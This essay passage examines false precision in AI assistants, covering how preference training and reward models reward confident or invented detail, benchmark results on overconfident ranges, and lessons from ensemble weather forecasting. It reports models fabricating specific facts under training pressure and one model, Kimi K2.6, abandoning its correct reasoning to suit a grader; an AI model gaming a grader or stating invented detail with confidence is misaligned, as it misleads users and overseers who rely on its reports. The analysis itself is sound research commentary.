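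Both experiments changed how confident an answer sounds but not how specific it is. The hedge also closely resembles the wording that made human advisers less popular in the sports experiments, but people in those experiments accepted odds and ranges. A reward model that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" might not penalise "there is a 75% chance that it was between 1922 and 1932".

### How training magnifies a small preference

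The last link is the training of the assistant. With the drift penalty described earlier, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels when one compares two answers:

new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose raters choose the exact year over the decade 65% of the time. If the reward model reproduces this preference, the reward gap is log(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62. Suppose also that the assistant initially gives an exact year 10% of the time and the decade 90% of the time, so the odds of an exact year are 1 to 9.

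With β at 0.5, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.62 / 0.5), or about 3.4, and the assistant gives an exact year about 28% of the time. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is nearly 500, and the share of exact years rises to about 98%, even though more than a third of the raters preferred the decade.

In this calculation, training doesn't make the exact years more accurate. If the reward model gives 1927 and 1924 the same reward, training makes both more likely in the same proportion. If, as before, an exact year is right 20% of the time and a decade 60%, then 56% of the assistant's replies are true before training and about 21% are true after training with β at 0.1.

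Preferences of about this size occur in real data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two replies used a list or similar formatting, raters chose that reply 65.5% of the time. Formatting differs from exact dates, but a similarly strong preference for exact dates would not be unusual.

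β can also be lower than in the example. Leng and colleagues started their training runs with β at 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.01, even a preference of 51% to 49% would in theory raise the share of exact years from 10% to 86%. Training usually stops well short of this theoretical end point, and their runs went through about 20,000 prompts only once. Rewards also vary from prompt to prompt, and an assistant has far more than two possible replies. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes and how strong the push can become, but it doesn't predict what a particular assistant will do.

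DPO drops the separate reward model but still has the same problem. It rearranges the same formula so that the change in an answer's probability serves as its reward. A DPO model that Leng and colleagues tested with identical answers also favoured high confidence scores.

### What happens to the assistants

If this account is right, assistants should sound surer after preference training than before. Zhou and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 to say how certain they were: the original, one that OpenAI had trained on example answers, and one that had also gone through preference training. The first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the third did the opposite. Llama 2 also shifted toward certainty between its original and chat versions.

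Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Cohere's Command 52B had high quality scores and relatively low assertiveness, so a model doesn't have to sound highly assertive to be rated well.

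Leng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The scores were fairly spread out before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

The effect on calibration was less consistent. Leng and colleagues write that standard preference training made calibration worse, but calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell in nine of their twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B. For Mistral 7B, it rose in five of the six comparisons in which the model answered without explaining its reasoning.

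A model's calibration error can fall without the model becoming less confident. When Llama 3 8B explained its reasoning on school mathematics problems, training raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its calibration error from 44 points to 26. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which was roughly 98% before training and almost 100% after it. The model solved more problems, but its confidence in its wrong answers remained close to 100%.

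### Why unfounded detail is cheap

An assistant can earn a higher reward by giving a better answer or one that only looks better. It would need evidence missing from its training text to give the right year for the courthouse more often, and a rater's preference doesn't supply that evidence. But preference training can easily make it give some year more often, because it can already write replies that include one.

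How well this pays depends on how often raters catch mistakes. Suppose an exact year gains 0.62 points over the decade and is wrong four times in five. Suppose also that the reply loses 3 points whenever a rater notices that the year is wrong. (The 3 is invented.) On average, giving an exact year then changes the reward by

0.62 − 0.8 × 3 × share of wrong years that raters catch

An exact year gains points on average as long as raters catch fewer than about 26% of the wrong years. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers caught roughly 57% of factual errors in cautious replies, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. If they caught wrong dates at the same rates, an exact year would lose points in a cautious reply but gain them in an ordinary or assertive one. An assistant would therefore score best by guessing a year and sounding sure of it.

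By the same reasoning, invention should be less rewarding where raters can easily see mistakes, as in code they can run. It is most rewarding for details that seem easy to know but are tedious to check, such as dates, page numbers and the names of minor officials.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B with a standard method and tested it on writing biographies. The reward often favoured longer and more detailed replies, and training on it led the model to make more false claims. The model itself judged which of its answers were better, so the result shows that a reward like this can increase false claims, but not which replies human raters would have preferred. The study also can't separate the effect of detail from that of length, because the favoured replies were both longer and more detailed.

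A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that training can produce invented detail even when the preferred answers are better. The researchers gave one copy of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, access to a search tool. Its biographies averaged 18.6 correct claims and 15.9 false ones, compared with 14.4 correct and 22.0 false without the tool. The researchers then used DPO to train a model without the tool, treating the biographies written with the tool as the chosen replies and the others as the rejected ones.

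A careful human rater would probably have made the same choices, since the chosen biographies were more accurate. But the trained model had no search tool when it wrote new biographies. It made about 28% more claims in total, with false claims rising from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography and correct claims falling slightly, from 13.5 to 12.7.

Lin and colleagues think this happened because the chosen replies contained facts that the model didn't know, so training on them taught it to state unfamiliar facts even when it had to make them up. Similarly, if raters reward an assistant for giving correct courthouse dates that it looked up, it may learn to give dates for courthouses that it can't look up. Better fact-checking by raters would not prevent this, because every date they approved would already be correct.

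These results come from small or old models and one kind of writing, so the numbers are a poor guide to current assistants. The experiment also compared two quite different sets of biographies, and the model may have picked up other habits from the chosen set. Still, this is close to a pure case of fabricated specificity, because the model learned to write with as much detail as a better-informed model without gaining that model's information.

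### When reward models favour vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models generally scored vague answers above specific ones, the opposite of what the account so far suggests. They tested four reward models on pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. To make each pair, they had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority view.

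They called a reply vague if it made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example, a user asks about the health benefits of exercise. The specific reply says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being.

The reward models chose the vague replies much more often than people did. On these pairs, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Three general-purpose AI models tested as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague replies more than people did. This matters because AI models now do much of the rating.

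This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people like specific answers and training passes this liking on. People in this experiment did prefer the specific replies more than the reward models did, in line with the research on human advisers. But the reward models did not reproduce that preference, so training an assistant on their scores would push it toward vaguer answers.

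Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to favour vague statements because these are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalise them less. This fits the calculation about wrong years. An assistant does better by avoiding claims that raters could refute when they catch many errors, but it can invent exact details with little risk of a penalty when they catch few. The same kind of training could therefore make an assistant vague on subjects its raters know well and falsely precise on subjects they don't.

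The experiment does not fully refute the original claim, however. Most of its questions about vagueness were open questions from researchers about natural language processing, which have no single correct answer. The vague replies also covered more topics than the specific ones, so the reward models may have been rewarding breadth. And none of the replies was vague in the way "the 1920s" is when the question asks for a year. That answer is coarse but definite because it rules out most of history, while "supports health" rules out almost nothing.

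The vague replies, such as "Exercise enhances well-being", didn't express any doubt either. A reward model can therefore give vague replies high scores and still penalise hedges, since vagueness lets an assistant avoid being wrong without saying it is unsure.

The evidence about length is also mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer replies until they became repetitive. Fein and colleagues tested reward models with correct solutions to math problems, some about 170 words long and others padded to about 480. The 2023 model picked a short correct solution over a wrong one only half the time, but picked a padded correct solution 84% of the time. The four recent models did worse when the correct solution was padded, and the accuracy of one fell from 81% to 56%.

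The developers of the recent models tried to remove the bias towards long replies and seem to have overcorrected, at least on mathematics. So the theory that assistants invent details mainly to lengthen their replies would fit the older reward model better than the newer ones. It also wouldn't easily explain the courthouse example, since "1927" is shorter than "probably the 1920s".

Of the three features, expressed confidence has the clearest evidence, because Leng, Fein and their colleagues changed only how sure the answers sounded. The effect of length depends on the reward model. For specificity, the best-controlled test suggests the opposite effect, and none of these studies compared an exact year with a decade while keeping the tone the same.

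A narrower explanation fits all of these results. Raters and reward models penalise replies that admit doubt, and raters also penalise replies that don't answer the question. The best way to avoid both penalties depends on the question. If the user asks when workers finished the courthouse, the safest reply is "1927" with no caveat, because a broad remark about the building's history wouldn't answer the question. If the user asks what the courthouse is like, the assistant can call it an important local landmark with a rich history, which sounds just as confident and is much harder to get wrong.

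## How much false precision current models show

Unlike most of the training experiments, newer tests cover models from 2025 and 2026, but none measures false precision directly. Testers would need to know how good the model's grounds were for each answer. Instead, they look for signs of false precision, such as ranges that miss the true value too often or wrong answers to questions the model could have declined.

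### Ranges that are too narrow

*Coverage* is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. If only 60% of a model's 90% ranges contain the true value, the ranges are too narrow for the evidence, which is false precision even though the model gave a range instead of a single figure.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about recent events, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025, and asked for ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The events came after the models' training data ended, but the models could search a collection of older news articles. No model's ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, while GPT-5.4 had 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2 had 61.5%. The models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were worse, but not wide enough. Most models'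 ranges contained over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

Results were much worse in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked 11 models for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. Only 9% to 44% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The rate was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.2, and less than 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

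Both studies included Claude Opus 4.5. In a version of the forecasting test without the search tool, its 90% ranges contained the correct answer 65% to 73% of the time. That is far more often than its 95% ranges did in the other study, even though 95% ranges should contain the answer more often. How overconfident a model is depends heavily on the questions, so no single figure can describe it.

Some of Hobor and colleagues' questions may also have led models to give narrow ranges. One asked what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", without defining "extremely high". It then asked for a "95% confidence interval", which for a survey result usually means the sampling error. That error is small in a large survey, so some models may have reported it instead of their own uncertainty. People don't necessarily do better. In the experiment by Yaniv and Foster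 described earlier, people's 95% ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.5's, though on different questions.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested whether models give wider ranges when asked for higher confidence. Their FermiEval benchmark uses rough estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. On average, the 99% ranges from the small, cheap models they tested contained the answer about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, they built a second set of ranges. They had the model reply with a single whole number, looked up the probability it gave to each possible number, and included the most likely numbers until their probabilities added up to the required confidence.

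| Confidence requested | Coverage of the ranges GPT-4o-mini wrote | Coverage of ranges built from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level had almost no effect on how often its written ranges contained the true answer. Ranges built from its probabilities contained the answer far more often, which means those probabilities included information about the model's uncertainty that was missing from its replies. This is about as close as any of these tests comes to observing false precision directly. However, on a score that penalises both misses and width, the probability-based ranges did worse than the written ones at 90%, though better at 95% and 99%.

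FermiEval's answer key also seems to contain mistakes. Pennsylvania covers about 119 billion square metres and a penny about 285 square millimetres, so covering the state would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies. The key gives 10¹³. A model that answered "between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵" would be right but scored as a miss. If the key has many such mistakes, even well-calibrated 99% ranges would contain its answer less than 99% of the time. These mistakes probably don't explain most of the shortfall, since the wider ranges reached 90%.

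Whether models are overconfident can depend on the subject. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross et al., 2025) asked six models, including o4-mini, to give full probability distributions for 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in their training text, such as the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. The models' estimates were about as accurate as those from a random sample of five, which in this example would mean looking up five such companies. The models were overconfident about company finances and health but underconfident about jobs and pay. Their stated uncertainty was a good guide to their accuracy on health, but not consistently on the other two subjects.

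The newest models have the same trouble with ranges even when they have data to work from. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, write code to analyse invented datasets for which the true answers were known. The models' 95% ranges contained the true answer less than 95% of the time on both an ordinary exam and a harder one. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred near the true answer but too narrow, so the model had estimated the quantity well but overstated how precisely the data could determine it.

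Coverage has the same limits as other measures of calibration. A model can score perfectly by giving very wide ranges, so testers also have to look at width. Coverage also can't be measured when the model gives a single answer, such as "1927", without a range.

### Wrong answers and declined ones

For short factual questions, testers often sort replies into correct, wrong and not attempted. The best-known such test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. Counting unattempted questions separately matters because a model that guesses will usually get a few more right than one that doesn't.

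In 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on the SimpleQA benchmark. The o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. If only correct answers count, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The AA-Omniscience index, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, uses a different set of questions. A model gains a point for each correct answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. Applied to the SimpleQA results, this rule would give GPT-5-thinking-mini a score of −4 and o4-mini a score of −51.

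Most questions on such tests ask for an exact name, date or number, so a wrong answer is usually also falsely precise. But the tests don't detect false precision in correct answers. If a model guesses "1927" and happens to be right, it gets full credit. SimpleQA also grades hedged answers the same way as confident ones, so "I'm not sure, but I think 1927" counts as wrong if the year is wrong. A true reply of "the 1920s" counts as not attempted, the same as "I don't know".

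It is also hard to say which questions a model should have declined, since that depends on the model's knowledge. Leban and colleagues avoided this problem by including questions that nobody could answer from the information given. In one of their scenarios, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. Without further assumptions, the data can't show irrigation's average effect on erosion, however many farms they cover.

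Most models replied that the effect could be worked out anyway. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, assumed the relationship was linear, which nothing in the scenario supported. Across both exams, mistakes of this kind outnumbered needless refusals by about three to one, although GPT-5.5 made more needless refusals. Even models that got nearly every answerable question right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

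GPT-6 Astra was the exception and declined reliably on both exams, but it finished only fourth overall on the harder exam because its ranges were weaker than its best estimates. So a model can learn to recognise when no answer is possible without learning how exact an answer should be. The test also made declining easier than it usually is in conversation, because the instructions told models how to report that a question had no answer, and users rarely say they would accept that reply.

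### Answers at the wrong grain

A test that accepts only the exact answer can't distinguish a model that could name the right decade from one that could only guess. Yona and colleagues built a test that also accepts coarser correct answers. They had a language model write these for 12,452 questions, based on short descriptions from the online database Wikidata. If the question is where Fiona Lewis was born, the test accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. The researchers applied their scoring rule, described earlier, and also counted how often an answer was correct at any level of detail.

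Accepting coarser answers as correct made little difference to the models' scores, because they nearly always gave a specific answer, right or wrong. When the researchers instead collected several answers to each question and reported only what those answers had in common, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average. So the models often had correct but less specific information that their ordinary replies didn't show. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

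Some of the coarser answers the test accepts would be of little use. For "Who is August von Hayek's child?", it accepts "an economist" as well as "Friedrich Hayek". The researchers checked a sample of 124 questions by hand and found no false answers, but 6% had a trivial answer, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

The method also needs a list of acceptable answers for every question. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure that can score the grain of any text without such a list. It places words and phrases in a mathematical space where general terms lie near the centre and specific ones lie further out. A second model, trained on the questions from Yona and colleagues, combines a phrase's distance from the centre with its position relative to 999 reference points to produce a score from 0 to 100, where lower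 means finer. For example, "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55. Given two answers to the same question, the measure identifies the finer one 89% of the time.

The researchers then scored the replies of open-weight models, from Qwen3 0.6B to DeepSeek V3.2, on 16,689 questions from four tests. The average score was 66.0 for wrong replies, 69.6 for correct ones and 72.5 for replies that declined to answer. The lower score means wrong replies were slightly more specific than correct ones, as one would expect if models invent detail.

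But the models were also wrong more often when the question required a finer answer. The reference answers averaged 45.8 where the models were wrong and 59.4 where they were right. Relative to these reference answers, wrong replies were coarser than correct ones. Ellinger and colleagues suggest that models match the level of detail a question implies and don't adjust it to their confidence. They may be right, but the averages would look much the same if questions that require exact answers were simply harder. And since Granuscore measures only how fine an answer is, it doesn't show whether an exact answer is well founded or invented.

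The precision of a numerical answer depends partly on how many digits it has. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level materials science, includes a problem that requires reading a metal's strength off a graph and calculating the greatest load a rod can bear. GPT-4o typically read the strength as 450 newtons per square millimetre and gave a load of 57,915 newtons. If that reading were off by 5, the load would change by more than 600 newtons, so the last three digits are meaningless.

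OpenAI's o1 consistently rounded its answer to 58,000 newtons, and GPT-5 behaved similarly. The more capable models in each family tended to give fewer digits, which is encouraging. But the test marked 57,915 as correct, because it could be rounded to three digits, and 58,000 as wrong for having only two. Rounding changed the answer by about 0.15%, while misreading the graph by 5 would change it by more than 1%. A model trained to do well on this problem would learn to keep the meaningless digits.

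### Questions with thin evidence

Many questions people ask assistants don't have a single correct answer that a program can check. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 such questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its fact checkers scored the replies for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and what it calls civic responsibility.

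The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics, such as asylum support. However, some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These single answers are a form of false precision that interval tests don't measure, because the honest answer is "it depends where you live" rather than a wider range.

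Repeating the questions also showed whether the answers were stable. An answer that changes from day to day may not be well founded, as with the different birthdays ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils. But a chatbot that searches the web could also change its answer because it found a better page. The study used only 22 questions, all chosen with British users in mind, so it is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them.

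In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the chatbots it asked about an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window said the picture was real. Sometimes the chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of answers Full Fact checked. That rate would probably be higher than for ordinary questions, because Full Fact deliberately chose false claims.

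Medical evidence is often weak. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, cites a study of 1,567 health interventions that found high-certainty evidence for only about 10%, moderate-certainty evidence for 30%, low for 34% and very low for 24%. An assistant that sounded equally sure about all of them would often overstate the evidence, and McNeil, who founded the health-evidence company Metafact, argues that chatbots do this.

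McNeil cites a study in which researchers put 50 health questions to five free chatbots from 2025. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds on nutrition, stem cells and athletic performance. The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts.

That last figure is less damning than it may seem, because every question had a clear, evidence-based answer, so declining would usually have been a mistake. The researchers had also worded the questions to nudge the chatbots towards wrong answers, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use. A better test of false precision would use questions about treatments with strong, moderate and weak evidence, and measure whether the chatbots sound less sure as the evidence gets weaker.

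### What changes when the request changes

High error rates don't show that users' demands for exact answers caused the errors. A model might give a wrong year because the user asked for a year, because training taught it to sound sure, or because its training text contained the wrong year. Researchers would have to ask the same question in different ways to separate these causes.

Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for ranges, sometimes specifying 90% confidence and sometimes not. Without the 90% instruction, the share of ranges that contained the correct answer fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Small changes in a request can therefore change how precise an answer is.

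The narrower ranges aren't necessarily less honest, though. If nobody specified a confidence level, a model could reasonably give a range with an estimated 70% chance of being right, and 68% coverage would then be quite good. But a reader who sees only "between 4.5 and 5 million" can't tell whether the confidence level is 70% or 95%.

Renda and colleagues also varied their requests to o4-mini and GPT-4o. In one version, the models chose a probability distribution and set its parameters directly. In another, they estimated points on it, such as a value with only a 5% chance of being too high. Neither the type of request nor changes to the general instructions made much difference. But the researchers told the models to express uncertainty in every version, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do for a user who wanted one number.

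Models sometimes give a range when the user hasn't asked for one. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, it estimated 4.76 million and added a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. This is only one example, and models may give ranges more readily for forecasts than for questions about the past.

On the irrigation problem, Kimi K2.6 correctly worked out that the data could show the effect only for some farms, not the average for all of them. According to Leban and colleagues, it then went against its own reasoning because of a guess about what the grader would accept. A single case can't show how common this is, and the model was trying to satisfy a grader, not a user.

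None of these tests includes two versions of the same question, one requesting an exact figure and the other a range. For the courthouse, a tester could ask some copies of a model "What year was it finished?" and others "Roughly when was it finished?" If the first group gave bare years and the second gave decades, the wording would be at least partly responsible for the extra precision. If both groups answered "1927", something other than the wording would have to explain the precision.

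## How weather forecasting moved from single runs to ensembles

When a single run of a weather model predicts 24°C for Saturday afternoon, the user has little idea how far to trust that figure. Someone who gets a bare "1927" from an AI assistant has the same problem. Weather forecasters have worked on this problem since the 1980s, with the big advantage that they can later compare their forecasts with the actual weather.

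A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change, a few minutes at a time. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because instruments sample the air in only some places. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences at the start can grow into large ones. In an invented example, an error of 0.2°C that doubles every two days reaches 6.4°C after ten days. Better instruments that halved the starting error would delay the 6.4°C error by only two days. Real errors grow less regularly, and they level off once the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season.

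Single runs can therefore differ widely. *Why one weather forecast is never enough* (Gaze, 2026) compares two forecasts for 21 June 2026. In the American GFS model's forecast, London reached 36°C, a record for June. In the forecast from an AI model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), temperatures barely reached 20°C. The two models work differently, so chaos may not explain the whole gap, but a person who saw only one chart would not have known about the disagreement.

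Ken Mylne, who led ensemble development at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, explains the limits of a single run in the Royal Meteorological Society's *How to interpret an ensemble forecast*. The run starts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere, but it doesn't show how confident to be in the result, or even whether that result is the most likely one. Without more information, a forecaster can only use the normal range for the time of year.

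### How an ensemble works

To make an ensemble, forecasters first estimate the current state of the atmosphere and how large the errors in that estimate are likely to be. They then change the estimate slightly, in keeping with those errors, and run the model from each altered version. Mylne gives 20 to 50 runs as typical. ECMWF makes 51, according to its *Ensemble weather forecasting* (2020). One is a control run, which uses the best data and an unaltered model. The other 50 start from slightly different states and use slightly different versions of the model, because the model is an approximation too.

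Suppose 20 runs give these maximum temperatures for Saturday, in °C, sorted from coolest to warmest:

17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 21, 22, 22, 22, 23, 23, 24, 25, 27, 29

The median is 21°C, which can serve as a best estimate. The full range is 17 to 29°C, and about half the runs fall between 20 and 23°C. Three of the 20 runs reach at least 25°C, so the estimated chance of a day that warm is 15%. The warmest run is twice as far from the median as the coolest, which "21°C, give or take 4" would not show. If the forecaster had made only one run and it had come out at 24°C, they could not have known that 16 of the other 19 would be cooler.

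The chance of passing a threshold is often the most useful of these figures for making decisions. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a city that could put relief supplies in place before a heatwave at one twentieth of the cost of being caught unprepared, so it should prepare whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5%. If the danger began at 25°C, the 20 runs above would justify preparing, even though the best estimate is a mild 21°C.

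Small ensembles are a crude guide to rare events, and an event that appears in no run can still happen. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 100, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 runs will include it, and about a 60% chance that none of 50 will.

The forecaster also has to choose carefully which event the probability describes. If every run has one shower on Saturday, the chance of rain that day is 100%, even if most of the day is dry in all of them. The Met Office's *Changes & Updates* describes a new daily figure, planned for early 2026, that accounts for how much of the day is wet, partly to avoid this result.

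### Why a fixed error bar is not enough

Mylne acknowledges in the Royal Meteorological Society article that forecasters could produce ranges and probabilities with much less computing. They could make a single run, look up how large past forecast errors were, and attach the same error bar every day. The main advantage of an ensemble is that its spread changes with the weather. The runs stay close together on some days, when the forecaster can be confident, and drift far apart on others.

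Suppose half of all days are settled, and 90% of temperatures on those days fall within 2°C of the forecast. On the other half, which are unsettled, 90% fall within 6°C. If the errors on each kind of day follow a bell curve, a fixed error bar would have to extend about 4.7°C either way to contain the actual temperature 90% of the time overall. It would do so almost every time on settled days but only 80% of the time on unsettled ones. An ensemble that could distinguish the two kinds of day would give ranges that contain the temperature 90% of the time on both, and those ranges would be narrower on average, at 4°C either way.

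Both methods are equally well calibrated over the year, but the fixed error bar doesn't show which days to worry about. An assistant that ends every reply with the same warning that it can make mistakes has this weakness too. The warning may be true on average, but it doesn't help the user decide whether to check the date of the courthouse or the capital of France.

Confidence in a forecast can vary by place as well as by day. *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office* (Mylne, 2025) shows a three-day forecast for the "Beast from the East", a snowstorm that hit Britain in March 2018. The runs agreed on heavy snow showers near the north-east coast but differed widely about the south-west of England. The Met Office gave the south-west a yellow warning, for a low likelihood of a high impact, and raised it to red later as the uncertainty shrank. A single run would have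 shown either heavy snow in the south-west or none, giving forecasters no grounds for an intermediate warning.

### Correcting ensembles that are too narrow

An ensemble's range of forecasts can also be too narrow. All the runs may share the same faults in the model, and the changes to the starting state may not cover every way it could be wrong. The real weather then falls outside the range too often, a problem forecasters call *under-dispersion*.

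One way to detect an ensemble that is too narrow is to count how often the real value lands in each position among the runs. Twenty runs leave 21 positions: below all of them, above all of them, or in one of the 19 gaps between. If the real weather behaves like one more run, each position is equally likely, so the temperature should fall outside the whole range about 2 times in 21, or 10% of the time. If it does so 30% of the time, the ensemble is too narrow. Forecasters also compare the spread of the runs with the typical error of their average, which should match over many forecasts.

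The simplest correction uses the same records. If the average of the runs has typically missed by 3°C, but the runs have typically differed from their average by only 2°C, the forecaster can multiply each run's distance from the average by 1.5. In the Saturday example, where the average is about 21.6°C, this moves the run at 24°C to just above 25°C and raises the forecast chance of reaching 25°C from 15% to 20%.

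Weather services use more elaborate versions of this idea. The Met Office's *Parallel Suite 43 release notes* describe a "long-standing issue of too-little ensemble spread" in its global ensemble. Part of the solution was to add changes during each run, based on an archive of corrections made to earlier forecasts using observations, so the model's past errors help determine how far apart the new runs drift. The Met Office also calibrates the results statistically after the runs, which improved its forecasts of temperature, wind and visibility in the January 2026 upgrade, according to its *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview*.

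This work is ongoing because each improvement to the model can leave the spread too narrow or too wide. The Met Office's January 2026 upgrade made its global forecasts more accurate but left the runs slightly closer together. Smaller errors justified some of that narrowing, and the Met Office increased the random changes to the model to offset part of the rest. Mylne lists insufficient spread as a continuing problem for detailed regional ensembles like the UK's. ECMWF made the opposite correction in May 2026, adjusting its ensemble to reduce the spread of winds near the ground.

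The standard test of an ensemble can favour false precision. Price and colleagues point out that forecasters usually check an ensemble against a single best estimate of what the weather was, as if that estimate contained no errors. For forecasts a few hours ahead, an ensemble that leaves out uncertainty about the starting state can score better than one that represents it accurately. The effect is much smaller for longer forecasts, whose errors are far larger than those in the estimate.

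### When the average describes weather that no run predicts

Averaging an ensemble's runs into a single forecast often works well for temperature, but it can be badly misleading when the runs fall into separate groups. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, and it hits each town in 25 of the 50 runs. The town it hits gets winds of 120 km/h, and the other gets 20 km/h. The average is 70 km/h for both towns, which no run predicts. If both towns prepared for that average, the one hit by the storm would be unprepared for its destructive winds.

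Averaging can even remove the wind from a forecast. If half the runs have a 50 km/h wind from the west and half from the east, the average wind is zero. A median doesn't solve the storm problem either, since it would also fall between the two groups. Mylne notes in the Royal Meteorological Society article that forecasts with two separate peaks are unusual. When they occur, the useful forecast is that each town has about an even chance of a severe storm.

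The same applies to facts. If an assistant has some evidence that the courthouse dates from 1895 and some that it dates from 1931, all of that evidence counts against "about 1913".

Forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019 and caused more than $17 billion of damage, show a milder form of the problem. Price and colleagues made 50 forecasts of the typhoon with GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. Individual forecasts had sharp, realistic detail both one day and 15 days ahead. Their average was somewhat blurry at one day and much blurrier at 15, because the forecasts put the same features in different places. The predicted tracks covered a wide area a week before landfall and a narrow one the day before. A forecaster who looked only at the average would have missed both the storm's detail and the range of places it might hit.

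### How training blurs a forecast or preserves its spread

The first AI weather models produced something close to this blurry average in a single run. Developers trained them on decades of past weather to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. In the storm example, a forecast of 70 km/h for one town is wrong by 50 whichever way the storm goes, so its squared error is always 2,500. A forecast of 120 km/h is right half the time and wrong by 100 the other half, so its squared error averages 5,000. The model therefore does better in training by forecasting 70 km/h, even though neither outcome brings that wind speed.

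*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the same incentive as a "double penalty". A model that forecasts a storm in the wrong place loses points both where it put the storm and where the storm was, while a model that smooths the storm away loses points only once. The incentive to smooth grows at longer range, as the storm's position becomes less certain. When ECMWF trained its AI model, the AIFS, with this kind of scoring, the forecasts lost small-scale detail between the first day and the tenth. Such models still gave useful predictions, including of many extreme events.

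A blurred forecast is still falsely precise, because someone who looks up one of the towns sees "70 km/h" and no sign that the two likely speeds are 20 and 120. An assistant rewarded only for exactly right answers does best by naming the single most likely year, so its answer is sharp rather than blurred. The cause is similar in that both models are trained to give one answer, with no reward for reporting the spread.

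Running a blurry model many times from different starting states doesn't fully restore what it has lost. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and the ensemble was consistently overconfident even after they made extra changes to the starting states. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on only 27% of the combinations of weather variable, height and lead time that they tested.

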